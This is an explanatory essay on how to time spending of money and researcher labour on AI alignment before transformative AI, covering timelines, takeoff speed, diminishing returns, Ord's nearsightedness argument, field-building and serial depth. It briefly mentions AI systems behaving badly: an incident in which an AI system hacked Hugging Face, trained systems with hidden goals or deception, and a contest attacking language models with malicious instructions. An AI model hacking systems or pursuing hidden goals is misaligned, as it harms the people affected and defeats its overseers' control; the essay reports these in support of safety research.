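# When to spend labour and money on AI alignment before transformative AI

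## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what people want, including systems more capable than the people in charge of them. Many who work on it expect AI to eventually change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and they want the problem solved, or at least under control, by then. The question is how much of the available money and effort should go into alignment now, and how much should wait until such AI is close.

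A funder who has $100 million for alignment and no prospect of more can pay for research this year, or she can leave the money in the stock market and pay for research in five years. By then she will know more about what the dangerous systems look like and may be able to use AI systems to do much of the work. Similarly, a researcher who expects ten more working years can work on the problem as it looks today, or spend some of those years teaching people who will work on it later. Both have to guess when transformative AI will arrive. If they guess badly, the funder may be left with unspent money that was needed sooner, and the researcher may spend a decade working on a kind of AI that nobody builds any more.

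### Transformative AI, timelines and takeoff

The usual name for AI of this importance is transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. His colleague Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, later reported that most people who met this definition misunderstood it, so Karnofsky's more detailed version is worth having. On that version AI counts as transformative if it meets any one of these conditions:

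- it could do everything human scientists do in developing some technology that then drives a transition of that size;
- it could do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages;
- it is itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The term "transformative AI" is looser than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can. An AI that transformed the sciences but could do little else would still count as transformative AI.

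A person's timelines are the probabilities they give to different dates at which transformative AI might arrive. People often quote only the median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not, but this leaves out information that matters for planning. Two funders may share a median of 2032, but if one puts 5% on arrival before 2028 and the other puts 25%, the second has much more reason to hurry. Timelines also change. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It is a step towards transformative AI and may come well before it. The group's next update, later in the year, shortened its timelines slightly again.

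Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from substantially speeding up research to far exceeding human ability. The classic measure is the time from AGI to superintelligence, but both are hard to define precisely. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson preferred the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. In 2023 he gave about a 15% chance that this would take less than a year and about a 40% chance that it would take more than five.

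Takeoff speed and timelines are different things, as two invented scenarios show. In the first, timelines are short and takeoff is slow. AI starts to speed up research substantially in 2028, but slow experiments and a shortage of chips hold it back, and it takes six years to far exceed human ability. In the second, timelines are long and takeoff is fast. AI doesn't speed up research substantially until 2040, but it far exceeds human ability four months later. A funder in the first scenario has hardly any time to prepare before takeoff begins, but then has six years to watch, learn and pay for AI labour. In the second, she has fourteen years to prepare but only about four months to act once takeoff begins.

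Ajeya Cotra's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, in Planned Obsolescence, compares a fast and a slow takeoff from the same date. In both, AI automates the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in 2028. In the fast one, AI that improves AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, and technologies that would have taken humans centuries follow within months, weeks or even days. In the slow one, the feedback loop is held up until machines have also taken over physical work such as making chips, and the world becomes unrecognisable over years. Cotra suspects that most people who are sceptical of the danger expect no takeoff at all.

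The start date and speed of takeoff can each change without the other, but they may still be correlated. Cotra thinks a slower takeoff probably goes with a later start. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes the same claim, on the ground that if each improvement in AI is hard and expensive to get, AI will both arrive later and improve more slowly once it has arrived. Davidson also found an effect in the opposite direction. For a given difficulty of building AGI, a slow takeoff means that helpful AI appears early and speeds up the rest of the work. In his model, a takeoff two years shorter delayed full automation by three years. Which effect is larger depends on what one is unsure about. If the main uncertainty is how hard AGI is to build, it is natural to assume that a slower takeoff goes with a later start. All four combinations of short or long timelines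 and slow or fast takeoff remain possible, though. Altman set them out as a two-by-two matrix in *Planning for AGI and beyond* and added that many at OpenAI thought short timelines with slow takeoff the safest quadrant.

### Diminishing returns and the best schedule

A spending schedule is a plan for what share of the available money or labour to use in each year. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) calculates a schedule for a funder who chooses how much to spend each year on research and how much on influence over AI developers. If every dollar spent in a given year did as much good as the last, the funder would simply spend everything in the best year.

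Diminishing returns prevent this, because each further unit of money or labour spent in the same period adds less than the one before. In any given year, there are only so many good projects and people able to run them. A funder spends its first million on the best projects, but by the fiftieth million it is funding projects it would have turned down in a year when it had less money.

How steeply returns diminish also matters. *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere, 2021), worked out with the economist Philip Trammell, uses a standard family of curves with a single parameter, η (eta). The value of one more unit is proportional to 1/x^η when x units are already in use. At η = 0, returns do not diminish. At η = 1, total value grows logarithmically, so doubling the amount in use halves the value of the next unit. At η = 2, doubling it cuts that value to a quarter.

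A second kind of diminishing return is easy to confuse with this one. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) describes how an extra year of work on a problem tends to achieve less when more work has already been done on it. This is also plausible, but unlike crowding within a year, it gives no reason by itself to spread spending out, because ten million dollars adds the same amount to the total whether it is spent in one year or over ten.

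Given diminishing returns within each period, a schedule is best when the last unit used at each date does equal good. If the last unit spent early does less good than one more unit would do late, the funder should move it to the later date and keep moving units until there is nothing more to gain.

Suppose she has six units to divide between an early date and a late one, and the good done by each successive unit is as follows.

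| Unit | Good done if spent early | Good done if spent late |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 12 |
| Second | 6 | 10 |
| Third | 4 | 8 |
| Fourth | 2 | 6 |
| Fifth | 1 | 4 |
| Sixth | 0 | 2 |

Spending the whole budget early yields 21, and spending it all late yields 42. The best plan spends two units early and four late, which yields 14 + 36 = 50. The last unit at each date then adds 6, and moving one unit in either direction lowers the total to 48. At every step in the table, a unit adds more late than early, yet the best plan still spends a third of the budget early. So even a sound argument that late work is worth more per unit does not show that early work should stop.

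Timelines affect the values in the late column. Suppose there is an even chance that transformative AI arrives before the late date, making the funder's savings useless. The expected late values then halve to 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The best plan becomes to spend three units early and three late, with the last unit at each date adding 4.

Interest can raise or lower early spending. If each unit saved in the original table doubles by the late date, where units beyond the sixth add nothing, the best plan is to spend three units early instead of two, for a total of 60. The three units the funder saves become six, so saving more would add nothing. Growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes the funder richer, which lets her spend more early, and this second effect is stronger when returns fall steeply. In Sempere's family of curves, a higher rate of return raises early spending when η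 is above 1 and favours saving when η is below 1.

In symbols, let V₁′ and V₂′ be the good done by one more unit early and late, r the return on savings between the two dates, and q the chance that the late date comes before transformative AI does. The best schedule then has

V₁′ = q × (1 + r) × V₂′

since a unit held back becomes 1 + r units, and these are of use only with probability q. If no split satisfies this, because even the first unit at one date does less than the last unit at the other, everything goes to the better date.

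The value of an early unit has to include its effect on what later units are worth, since it can change that, for instance by training the people whom later money will hire. The rule can also mislead where returns rise before they fall. Cook and Corlouer assume an S-shaped curve for the chance of success, on which a little preparation achieves almost nothing and a moderate amount achieves a lot. On such a curve, a schedule can pass the equal-value test and still be poor, so finding the best one requires comparing whole plans.

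### Why money keeps and labour does not

So far "units" could have meant dollars or hours of work, but money and labour change differently when they aren't used. In Sempere's model, capital left alone earns a return, while labour left alone shrinks as members of the movement leave or die. A funder who spends nothing this year has more to spend next year, but a researcher with ten years left to work who does nothing this year will then have nine.

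The researcher's real choice is therefore between direct work, meaning work on the alignment problem itself, and field-building, meaning work that increases the people, money, skill or influence available for alignment later. Field-building is the closest he can come to saving his labour for later. Suppose he teaches for his first two years and brings in two people as good as he is, and all three start direct work at the beginning of year three. If transformative AI arrives at the end of year ten, they will have done 24 researcher-years of direct work, against 10 if he had worked alone. If it arrives at the end of year three, the totals are equal at 3, and if it arrives a year earlier, they are 0 and 2. These numbers are invented and generous to field-building, but its value does depend on when transformative AI arrives, and an early arrival hurts the researcher more than the funder. A funder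 who sees it coming can still spend her remaining money, if there is anything good to spend it on, but the researcher cannot get his two years back.

People can convert labour into money or money into labour, at a loss. A researcher can take a well-paid job and donate the salary, and a funder can hire researchers if there are any to hire. Forethought expects that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, talent will be scarcer than funding, because new projects cannot absorb tens of billions of dollars in so short a time. Money saved for later may therefore come too late to be turned into work.

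Not every grant is "spending" in the sense that matters here. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later*, an essay for donors who care most about the long-run future, points out that much of what these donors fund, such as career development and community-building, is investment, because they hope to get back more people, money or influence than they put in. On this view, a donor who doesn't put money in the stock market is often choosing another investment with a better return. This fairly corrects the habit of treating "give now" and "use up now" as the same thing. The argument's weak point, which its author grants in the discussion below the essay, is that the resources must end up controlled by people whose judgement is as good as the donor's own later judgement. The people funded may change their views about what matters, a risk that shares don't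 carry, although the donor's views may change too.

### The considerations, and where the question came from

There are three main reasons to wait. The further away a risk is, the less we know about what will help, which Toby Ord calls nearsightedness. Finished work may also lose its value when new systems or methods appear, a problem known as obsolescence. And AI could provide cheap research labour in the late period, the stretch just before and during takeoff. There are also reasons to start early. An early start helps the field grow and makes it easier to correct a wrong course. It also allows for serial depth, the number of research stages that must follow one another however many people are available. Finally, transformative AI may come sooner than expected.

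The question took shape at Oxford, in writing on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Ord set out most of these considerations in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. The median expert in a then-recent survey gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. A year later, Cotton-Barratt's report also accounted for uncertainty about when such AI would arrive.

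A second line of work started from philanthropy in general. A patient philanthropist gives a benefit little or no less weight for coming later. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, concluded that on standard assumptions such a person should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. The model that Sempere and Trammell built the next year added labour and movement-building. They acknowledged that it left out the case in which the movement itself can noticeably reduce the risk of catastrophe in the near term. That is the main case for anyone working on alignment, and Cook and Corlouer built their model around it. Their funder has a probability for each possible year of AGI's arrival, holds a stock of safety research that may lose its relevance, and can make a last burst of spending if it becomes clear that AGI is near.

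## Why early work may be worth less

In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord begins his case for holding research back by imagining a woman who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the most pressing risk, that another part of the problem mattered more, that regulation would have done more good than research, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to do her work anyway. Ord blames her for leaving herself exposed to bad luck when she could have waited until she knew more, though not for failing to predict the future.

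### The nearsightedness argument

The argument behind the example has four premises:

1. The further away a threat is, the less anyone can tell about its form, its likelihood and what would help against it.
2. Research on a particular threat is worth much more if it fits those details.
3. The missing information will arrive before the threat does, with enough time left to use it.
4. The labour can wait, or something equally useful can take its place later.

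If all four hold and other things are equal, a unit of labour aimed at a particular risk does more good the later it is done.

Few people would dispute that distant threats are hard to see clearly, or that research has to fit the threat. The rest of the argument for waiting is less certain. If takeoff lasts only months, information about the threat may come too late to use. It may not come at all without early research. Labour also can't be stored, so researchers who wait have to do something else in the meantime. Ord suggests they build up resources that will be useful whatever form the threat takes, such as money, political influence and advocates for the cause.

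Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He didn't calculate the figure, but several moderate losses can multiply to produce a reduction that large. Suppose an early project has a 50% chance of aiming at the right problem in the right way. If it does, there is a 60% chance that nobody else would have done it in time and, if so, a 60% chance that its results still apply to the AI systems that matter. Suppose also that later tools would let the same effort achieve twice as much. The early project is then worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09 times as much as a late project with none of these losses.

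A real late project would also suffer some of these losses. If its chances of getting through the same three steps are 80%, 75% and 90%, it keeps 54% of its full value, and the early project is worth a sixth as much instead of an eleventh. These numbers are invented, and show only that a discount of Ord's size can arise without any single disaster and that it shrinks when late work is held to the same standard.

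The estimate also reflects conditions in 2014, when Ord expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 years or more ahead. Someone who now expects transformative AI in 2030 can already study similar systems, so they are less likely to work on the wrong thing. Early work may lose more of its value in other ways, because research tools now improve much faster than they did then.

### Four separate losses

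Ord gives several reasons early work may lose value. It may address the wrong risk or take the wrong approach, other people might have done it anyway, or later tools may make it much easier. Findings can also go out of date when AI systems change. Only some of these losses come from nearsightedness, meaning not knowing the future.

Better forecasting would help most by steering researchers away from the wrong risks and approaches. A researcher who had known in 2005 that the leading AI systems of the 2020s would be neural networks trained on vast amounts of text would have picked different problems, but still wouldn't have known which alignment methods work on those systems, since people usually find that out by trying.

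Forecasting helps less when findings go out of date. In *You should delay engineering-heavy research* (2025), the AI safety researcher Daniel Paleka considered whether each of the five papers he had contributed to in 2024 should have waited. He judged half of them mistimed, though in his notes he clearly faults the timing of only two. One reported on a contest in which some teams attacked language models with malicious instructions and others defended them. The results depended heavily on which models the teams used, and those models were soon out of date. With a good forecast, the organisers could have known that their findings wouldn't last, but they still couldn't have experimented on the models of 2026.

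The other mistimed paper tested whether AI forecasters give consistent answers. The test had little immediate use because good AI forecasters hardly existed yet, and Paleka thought the tools of 2025 would have cut the engineering work drastically. Paleka suggests assuming that the coding time for a project halves each year. A researcher should then start a large project now only if he can explain why it shouldn't wait two years and take a quarter of the engineering time. Such reductions in engineering work are easy to foresee, but even a researcher with perfect foresight would have to choose between starting now and waiting. The planners of a space probe face the same choice if a faster probe, launched fifteen years later, will overtake it.

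Some work is urgent. Paleka approved of the timing of a paper that exposed a security flaw in commercial language models, because such a finding loses value if attackers discover the flaw first. Even so, another group independently did much of the same work and published it a week later.

Duplication like this happens partly by chance, but it also depends on other people's incentives, which forecasters can study. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026) models an AI company that funds safety work until the last dollar spent on it earns the company as much as the last dollar spent on making its AI more capable. In the model, if an outside donor pays for safety work that the company finds commercially useful, the company buys less of it. The model is deliberately crude, and the essay acknowledges that people who care about catastrophe may do the work better than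 the company would have.

Some researchers expected this pattern. Rohin Shah's *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention* (2020) summarises conversations with four optimists, including Shah and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI. They expected mainstream machine learning researchers to try to fix the problem as evidence of it grew. According to the 2026 essay, commercial incentives for relevant safety work stayed quite low until recently and rose sharply after an incident in which an AI system hacked the company Hugging Face. If so, duplication becomes more likely as transformative AI approaches. That risk counts against much late work too, and favours work that companies won't pay for at any date, such as developing ways to verify an international treaty.

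### What became of the early programmes

Paleka's audit covers one year of one person's work. Alignment research from before 2020 provides a longer test, and two programmes from that time left enough of a record to judge.

Agent foundations is the mostly mathematical study of what it means for an agent to reason, decide and pursue goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) led this work, and hardly anyone else would have done it. Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher who now works on agent foundations, recalls in *What just happened?* (2026) that when he joined DeepMind in 2018, most of the researchers he met thought the company's mission of building AGI was eccentric. Funders held back too. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, less than a tenth of its AI safety funding that year, partly because agent foundations had so little support among AI researchers.

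Most of what people still use from the programme and the theoretical work around it is concepts and questions. Ngo's chief example is the idea that a trained system may have goals that differ from its training objective, a mismatch known as inner misalignment. One commenter on his essay traces current research on deception and inner misalignment more to early theory than to machine learning. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, still lists a "hidden optimiser" among the ways training can fail.

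Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts 24 research agendas that could address the difficulty of specifying human values, and six that could address corrigibility (an AI letting people correct it or switch it off). These counts are rough, since the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. They are also weak evidence that the old work is in use, because researchers can work on an old problem without using any of the old results.

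The mathematical work has held up less well. One early contributor, whom a well-known paper on cooperation between programs credits with its main result, commented on Ngo's essay that agent foundations has little connection with the AIs companies are building now. By the time of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, the institute was turning to advocacy and its agent foundations team was about to separate from it.

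People at MIRI judge the programme more favourably. In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, Duncan Sabien, who works there, called it "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. He acknowledged that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 produced essentially nothing, though he still thinks it was the right bet.

A critic in the same discussion pointed to the rise of deep learning. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was highly sceptical of neural networks for years and has since admitted the mistake. Sabien replied that the kind of AI was never crucial, because any sufficiently powerful system would be hard to make safe. That may defend MIRI's warning, but it is a weaker defence of the research, because a theorem may apply to only one kind of AI even if the danger is common to all. Ngo still expects agent foundations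 to help align neural networks, though he acknowledges that he has a stake in the matter. If he is right, the work is unfinished rather than wasted, but so far it has had little visible effect on the systems people use.

Learning from human feedback had almost the opposite outcome. People compare a system's answers, and training pushes the system towards the ones they prefer. Christiano and others developed the method as a first step towards scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The second part of Ngo's retrospective traces it from simple behaviours in toy environments to OpenAI's InstructGPT and then ChatGPT, and at DeepMind from a chatbot called Sparrow to Gemini. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times larger without such training.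 This result may somewhat overstate the smaller model's advantage, since it had been trained on the preferences of those same raters.

Developers have since come to rely less on human feedback. Anthropic began to replace it with feedback from AI systems in its "Constitutional AI" work, and other uses of AI assistance followed. All this was meant to prepare for a further stage of scalable oversight, but Ngo judges that, to a first approximation, that stage "never came". He credits one proposal, in which AI systems debate in front of a human judge, with real theoretical results.

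Christiano thought it increasingly certain as time went on that mainstream researchers would have invented the method anyway, and he thought that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the London AI company Conjecture, quotes him and disagrees. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the frontier and they faced little market pressure, so Conjecture saw no reason to assume that somebody would quickly pick up every good idea. Ngo takes the raters' preferences as evidence against Christiano. They do suggest that the method mattered, but companies also have more reason to find a method that makes their products much better. There is no clean historical comparison, because the researchers who brought the method to language models at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all said they were working on alignment.

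Ngo's main complaint about this work is that it sped up AI, because ChatGPT drew many billions of dollars into the field. He doesn't claim to know that this was bad for the world. If it was, Ord's discount overstates the value of some early work, because a discount can't reduce the value of research below zero.

### Waste or groundwork

In 2023, in the discussion below Conjecture's essay, Christiano himself judged most of what safety researchers do to be worth at most a tenth as much as research done close to a catastrophe. He thought the average was better than that, which would make sense if a few pieces were worth far more than the rest. He gave the figure in passing, while arguing about the harm of speeding up AI, and didn't say how he had reached it. It matches Ord's figure of a tenth, but both are personal judgements by people in the same small field, so their agreement is only weak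 evidence.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) estimates that alignment work since 2001 totals between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years. If alignment needs a fundamentally new idea, the essay says, most of this work was a waste of time or "at best a broad preliminary exploration". The essay rejects that premise, arguing that safety in most fields comes from adding one precaution after another.

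Preliminary exploration could still be worth a great deal, because knowledge often comes from somebody looking for it and not just with time, as the nearsightedness argument supposes. Ord accepts that some knowledge has to be sought, and would do some specialist research early to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it deserve attention. Agent foundations could then have been worthwhile without producing a usable theorem, if later researchers learned from it to check whether trained systems have hidden goals.

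Two commenters on Ngo's essay argued over a historical parallel, the steam engine. One pointed out that it came more than a century before thermodynamics, so scientists had real engines to measure. The other replied that James Watt's engine depended on Joseph Black's earlier research on heat. Theorists would have gained by waiting for the engine, but the engine would have been worse without some early theory.

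This defence of early work is too easy to make in hindsight. People remember the concepts that proved useful and forget the others, and some of the useful ones might have been obvious to anyone who had a suitable system to study. Dated predictions would help if somebody scored all of them. Sabien says that MIRI's warnings about deception and hacking are coming true. To test this, one could collect everything MIRI's researchers wrote before 2020 about how AI systems would behave, including predictions that failed, and have judges who aren't told who wrote what compare it with mainstream researchers' predictions from the same years.

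It would also help to know how quickly outsiders reached the same questions. If research groups with no ties to the alignment field began testing for hidden goals within months of getting the first systems that could have them, the early work saved only those months. It saved much more if such groups began years later, or only after reading the early papers. Research proposals and internal memos from the time would be better evidence than recollections, because they would show whether an old paper led anyone to run an experiment or abandon an approach.

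Even if early work passed both tests, a small part of it may have been enough to find the right questions, as Christiano's remark about the average suggests. But a funder in 2010 could not have identified the few important papers in advance, so the cost of finding them includes the cost of at least some of the work that led nowhere.

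## Why early work may be worth more

Ord's case for waiting applies to research on a particular threat. In the same Global Priorities Project essay, he argues that other kinds of labour are worth more the earlier people do them, for four reasons: course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth. He thought it plausible that an hour spent on growth or on finding a better direction in 2014 could produce ten times as much value. He also guessed that research on a particular threat done then could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Together, these figures, neither of which he calculated, would make an hour of field-building worth at least a hundred hours of early research.

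### Four reasons to start early

Early work may be worth more for four reasons. It can increase the hours people later spend on the field's research (growth), make those hours more productive (self-improvement), and direct them at a better target (course setting). Some research also can't begin until earlier research has finished (serial depth).

Course setting is worth more early because the field then spends longer on the better course. Suppose fifty alignment researchers are developing a method that won't work on more capable systems, and somebody shows this in a three-month study. If the researchers then switch to work that is twice as useful, doing the study a year earlier adds the equivalent of fifty person-years of the old work.

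Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like the human brain, applies the same reasoning to AI development as a whole. Researchers are already choosing between different ways to build AGI, mostly according to what will get them a job, a publication or a profit. Early evidence that one route is more dangerous could still influence those choices. But nearsightedness is a problem for course setting too. In 2005, someone following the best opinion of the day could easily have steered alignment research away from neural networks.

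Self-improvement covers any lasting gain in what a person or organisation can do that takes little effort to maintain. An alignment researcher who learns to design good experiments benefits in every later year, but learning to write code faster may not have lasting value if coding time halves each year, as Paleka suggests assuming. Ord thinks a particularly important improvement for an organisation or movement is to become less likely to collapse or to lose its chance of growing.

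Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. MATS, a programme that places newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in the field and that 10% founded organisations. Those organisations can hire and train more people.

Research has serial depth when the choice of what to try next depends on an earlier result. For example, researchers may train a model with a new safety method, search it for hidden goals, change the method and train another model. A thousand people can search the first model at once, but they can't start on the second until someone has learned enough from the first to build it.

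### What a year of recruiting is worth

Suppose a field has 100 full-time members and grows by 25% a year because its members bring in others. One member spends a year recruiting and brings in a person who would otherwise have done something else. The newcomer recruits as well as anyone, so the extra group also grows by 25% a year. Over T years it supplies

(1.25^T − 1) / 0.25

extra person-years of work. This comes to 8.2 person-years over five years and 110 over fifteen. The second figure is close to Ord's suggestion that an early hour of movement-building could well produce a hundred hours later.

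Ord expects such growth to level off once the people who are easiest to reach have joined. If this field can't grow beyond 400 people, it reaches that size in the eighth year with or without the extra recruit. From then on, the recruit only fills a place that somebody else would have taken.

| Assumption | Extra person-years over 5 years | Extra person-years over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 8.2 | 110 |
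| Ceiling of 400 people | 8.2 | 15 |
| No ceiling, but the recruit trains for two years first | 3.8 | 69 |

The ceiling makes no difference over five years but removes most of the benefit over fifteen. Training time removes a larger share of the benefit when less time is left. In the last row, it removes more than half over five years but only a little over a third over fifteen. With two years left, a recruit who needs two years of training contributes nothing. With one year left, even a recruit who needs no training only makes up for the year of direct work the recruiter gave up to find them.

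The totals in the table also overstate the gain in direct work. If recruiting one person takes a year of someone's work, people in a field growing by 25% a year must spend a quarter of their time recruiting. That leaves 6.2 person-years of direct work over five years and 82 over fifteen, if there is no ceiling.

Each additional person also adds less in a larger field. Without a ceiling, the extra group is always 1% of the size the field would otherwise be. If the value of a year's work grows logarithmically with the number of people, a 1% increase adds the same amount whether the field has 100 people or 2,000. The extra group then adds three times as much value over fifteen years as over five, although it does thirteen times as many person-years of work.

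The calculation depends most on why the field grows. If people join because of what they read in the news, the recruit doesn't increase the growth rate and adds only their own labour, which is five person-years over five years and fifteen over fifteen. A field-builder who takes credit for all of a popular field's growth will overestimate the value of her work.

Raising the ceiling can be worth much more than recruiting if there is time to benefit from it. If the recruiter had instead spent the year making room for 40 more people, the field would gain nothing for seven years, then 40 person-years of work each year, for a total of 320 by the end of year 15. Ord suggests treating growth that soon reaches a plateau as a kind of self-improvement, because most of its value comes from the higher level it settles at.

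### What growth needs and what it can damage

Ord's advice still leaves room for early research. He thinks it would be extremely hard to maintain a movement whose ideas stayed too abstract for long, and that a subject may need some serious research before mainstream academics take it up. Open Philanthropy's limited 2017 grant to MIRI shows that a lack of such credibility can limit funding. Early research that tests whether a risk is real is also worthwhile, as a form of course setting.

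Ord values all this work for its effect on later labour. By that standard, a paper whose results will be out of date in two years may still be worth writing if it persuades three able people to enter the field. But people can claim this benefit for almost any project, so a funder who accepts the argument should check afterwards who joined the field because of the work, and count those it put off.

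He also warns against growing as fast as possible, because this may lower the quality of a movement's discussions, change its core values or make it more likely to collapse. Newcomers can quickly become the majority. In a field that grows by 25% a year and loses nobody, about half the members have joined within the past three years. If it doubles every year, seven in eight have, and most newcomers then learn what the field is for from other newcomers.

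A larger field can also be fragile if most of its money comes from one funder. Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, so many organisations could be at risk at once if it changed its mind. A smaller field with several independent funders might keep a larger share of its people if one of them did so.

### How much research has to wait its turn

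A project that needs 100 person-years of work doesn't necessarily take 100 people one year. If s years of the work must happen in sequence and people can share out the other p person-years freely, then n people need at least

s + p/n

years. With four sequential years and 96 shareable person-years, ten people take 13.6 years, a hundred take about five, and a thousand take 4.1. If transformative AI is three years away, no number of people can finish in time.

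This is a strong reason to start the sequential part early, but not to do most of the labour early. In the example, a handful of people can do the four sequential years of work, and the other 96 person-years can wait until the field is larger, as long as they don't depend on each other. A funder persuaded by the serial-depth argument should therefore look for the longest chain of dependent steps and fund the first step.

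Byrnes argues that alignment work should start early because both the research and its acceptance may take a long time. Nobody knows how long it will take to learn how to build an AGI that reliably tries to do what people want, or whether that is possible, so he thinks it prudent to start now. Even a correct result may take decades to win acceptance, as evolution and plate tectonics did. People have to refine the arguments, gather evidence and write textbooks, and some opponents never change their minds and have to be replaced by a younger generation. Alignment research is of little use unless the people who build AGI follow it. Laws could compel them, but politicians would have to be convinced first, and Byrnes doubts that any government could enforce such laws perfectly.

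His argument about acceptance is more convincing than his argument about research. Not knowing how long a problem will take is a reason to allow extra time, but adding people can still shorten the research if they can divide the work. Adding people can't do much to make a profession change its mind faster. His examples are unusually slow, though, and companies adopted learning from human feedback quickly because it improved their products. Acceptance is likely to be slowest for precautions that cost developers money or delay a product, so research on those precautions has the strongest case for starting early.

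Byrnes grants that much of the technical work must wait until people know more about how AGI will be designed. He also accepts that if AGI built with present methods were five years away, there would almost certainly be no need to study brain-like AGI or any other alternative. He thought that scenario unlikely. Someone who now expects it can still accept his point about lead time, but should apply it to current systems.

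Ord was less sure about serial depth than about his other reasons. He agreed that research labour shouldn't all be saved for the last possible year, but he couldn't tell how many years ahead the work had to begin. The business examples he knew involved a couple of years at most, and he didn't know how to weigh such a lead against the risk of working on the wrong problem. Business projects may be a poor guide, since they usually involve building things people already know how to build. Still, without a better estimate, serial depth justifies keeping some research going at all times, but it doesn't show that any particular programme had to start ten years early.

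In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord describes how the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut their nuclear bomber fleets in a way the other side could check. Eventually somebody suggested sawing the planes in half where spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people come up with such ideas only after considering a problem for quite a long time. Researchers looking for ways to verify an agreement on AI may also need a long time. But it is unclear from this example whether the idea had to take that long or would have come sooner if more people had worked on the problem.

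### Was field-building the right priority?

In 2014, when Ord thought most of the risk was decades away, he advised giving priority to course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade, then turning more towards research on specific risks. As the risk came closer, career advice would change from building the movement to gathering flexible resources, and then to specialist technical work.

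The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, promoted the Global Priorities Project essay again in 2026 and asked whether the community had divided its resources well. One reader replied that the community still lacked the talent and power that big problems demand, and that people had more than once pulled resources out of projects that were growing well. Another wished it had invested in growth like the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages students to choose meaningful careers over highly paid ones. A third answered that people who expect AI soon have too much influence on the discussion. Three short replies can't settle the question, and they concern effective altruism as a whole rather than AI safety, which is now a field of its own. AI safety student groups are often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses.

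The size of the field is better evidence. By September 2025, about 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of them did technical work, which includes security and tests for dangerous abilities as well as alignment. The number of technical staff had grown by about 21% a year since 2010, with most of the increase after 2020. These estimates cover 115 organisations, count one of them twice, and leave out many researchers in universities and in China.

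If more field-building had raised the technical field's annual growth rate from 21% to 25% between 2014 and 2025, the field would have ended up about 43% larger. It would have meant doing less early research, but Ord estimated that this research was worth little anyway. His advice therefore looks good for 2014, but much of the growth came when AI itself became impressive, and nobody knows how much more recruiters could have added before then. Early recruits may have mattered most because they could found organisations and supervise newcomers once public interest arrived.

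Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives two examples of successful growth. Giving What We Can, which Ord launched with Will MacAskill in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, now has more than 10,000 members. AI governance, a field that Allan Dafoe was trying to found when Ord met him ten years ago, now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord, himself a participant, chose these examples after they had succeeded, so they show how much growth can achieve but provide little evidence of how often it does.

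Ord still thinks people working on transformative AI probably undervalue projects that take five years or more to pay off. But he now adds, in favour of direct work, that AI safety is likely to be more neglected today than later, so an extra researcher can make more difference now. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance that transformative AI arrives before the work is finished.

The supply of beginners has changed the case for recruiting. Fellowship organisers expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete programmes in technical AI safety research in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the field a year earlier. If 80% of them stayed in the field, as MATS graduates have, it would more than double in a year. Either the count of the field leaves out many people, or a large share of these graduates won't find work in it.

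Getting a first training place can be hard, but the training is often short. Most of the programmes listed in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) require neither a PhD nor machine learning publications. A paid residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders lasts between six weeks and six months. Applicants may wait longer than that to start, because most programmes admit people only once or twice a year and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

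Experienced people are much harder to find. Most fellows are junior and need supervision, so employers short of senior researchers look for recruits who can already work independently. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide choose AI safety projects for funders, and together they give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Another thousand applicants would therefore add little, while one more good research manager might let an organisation take on several of the people it now turns away.

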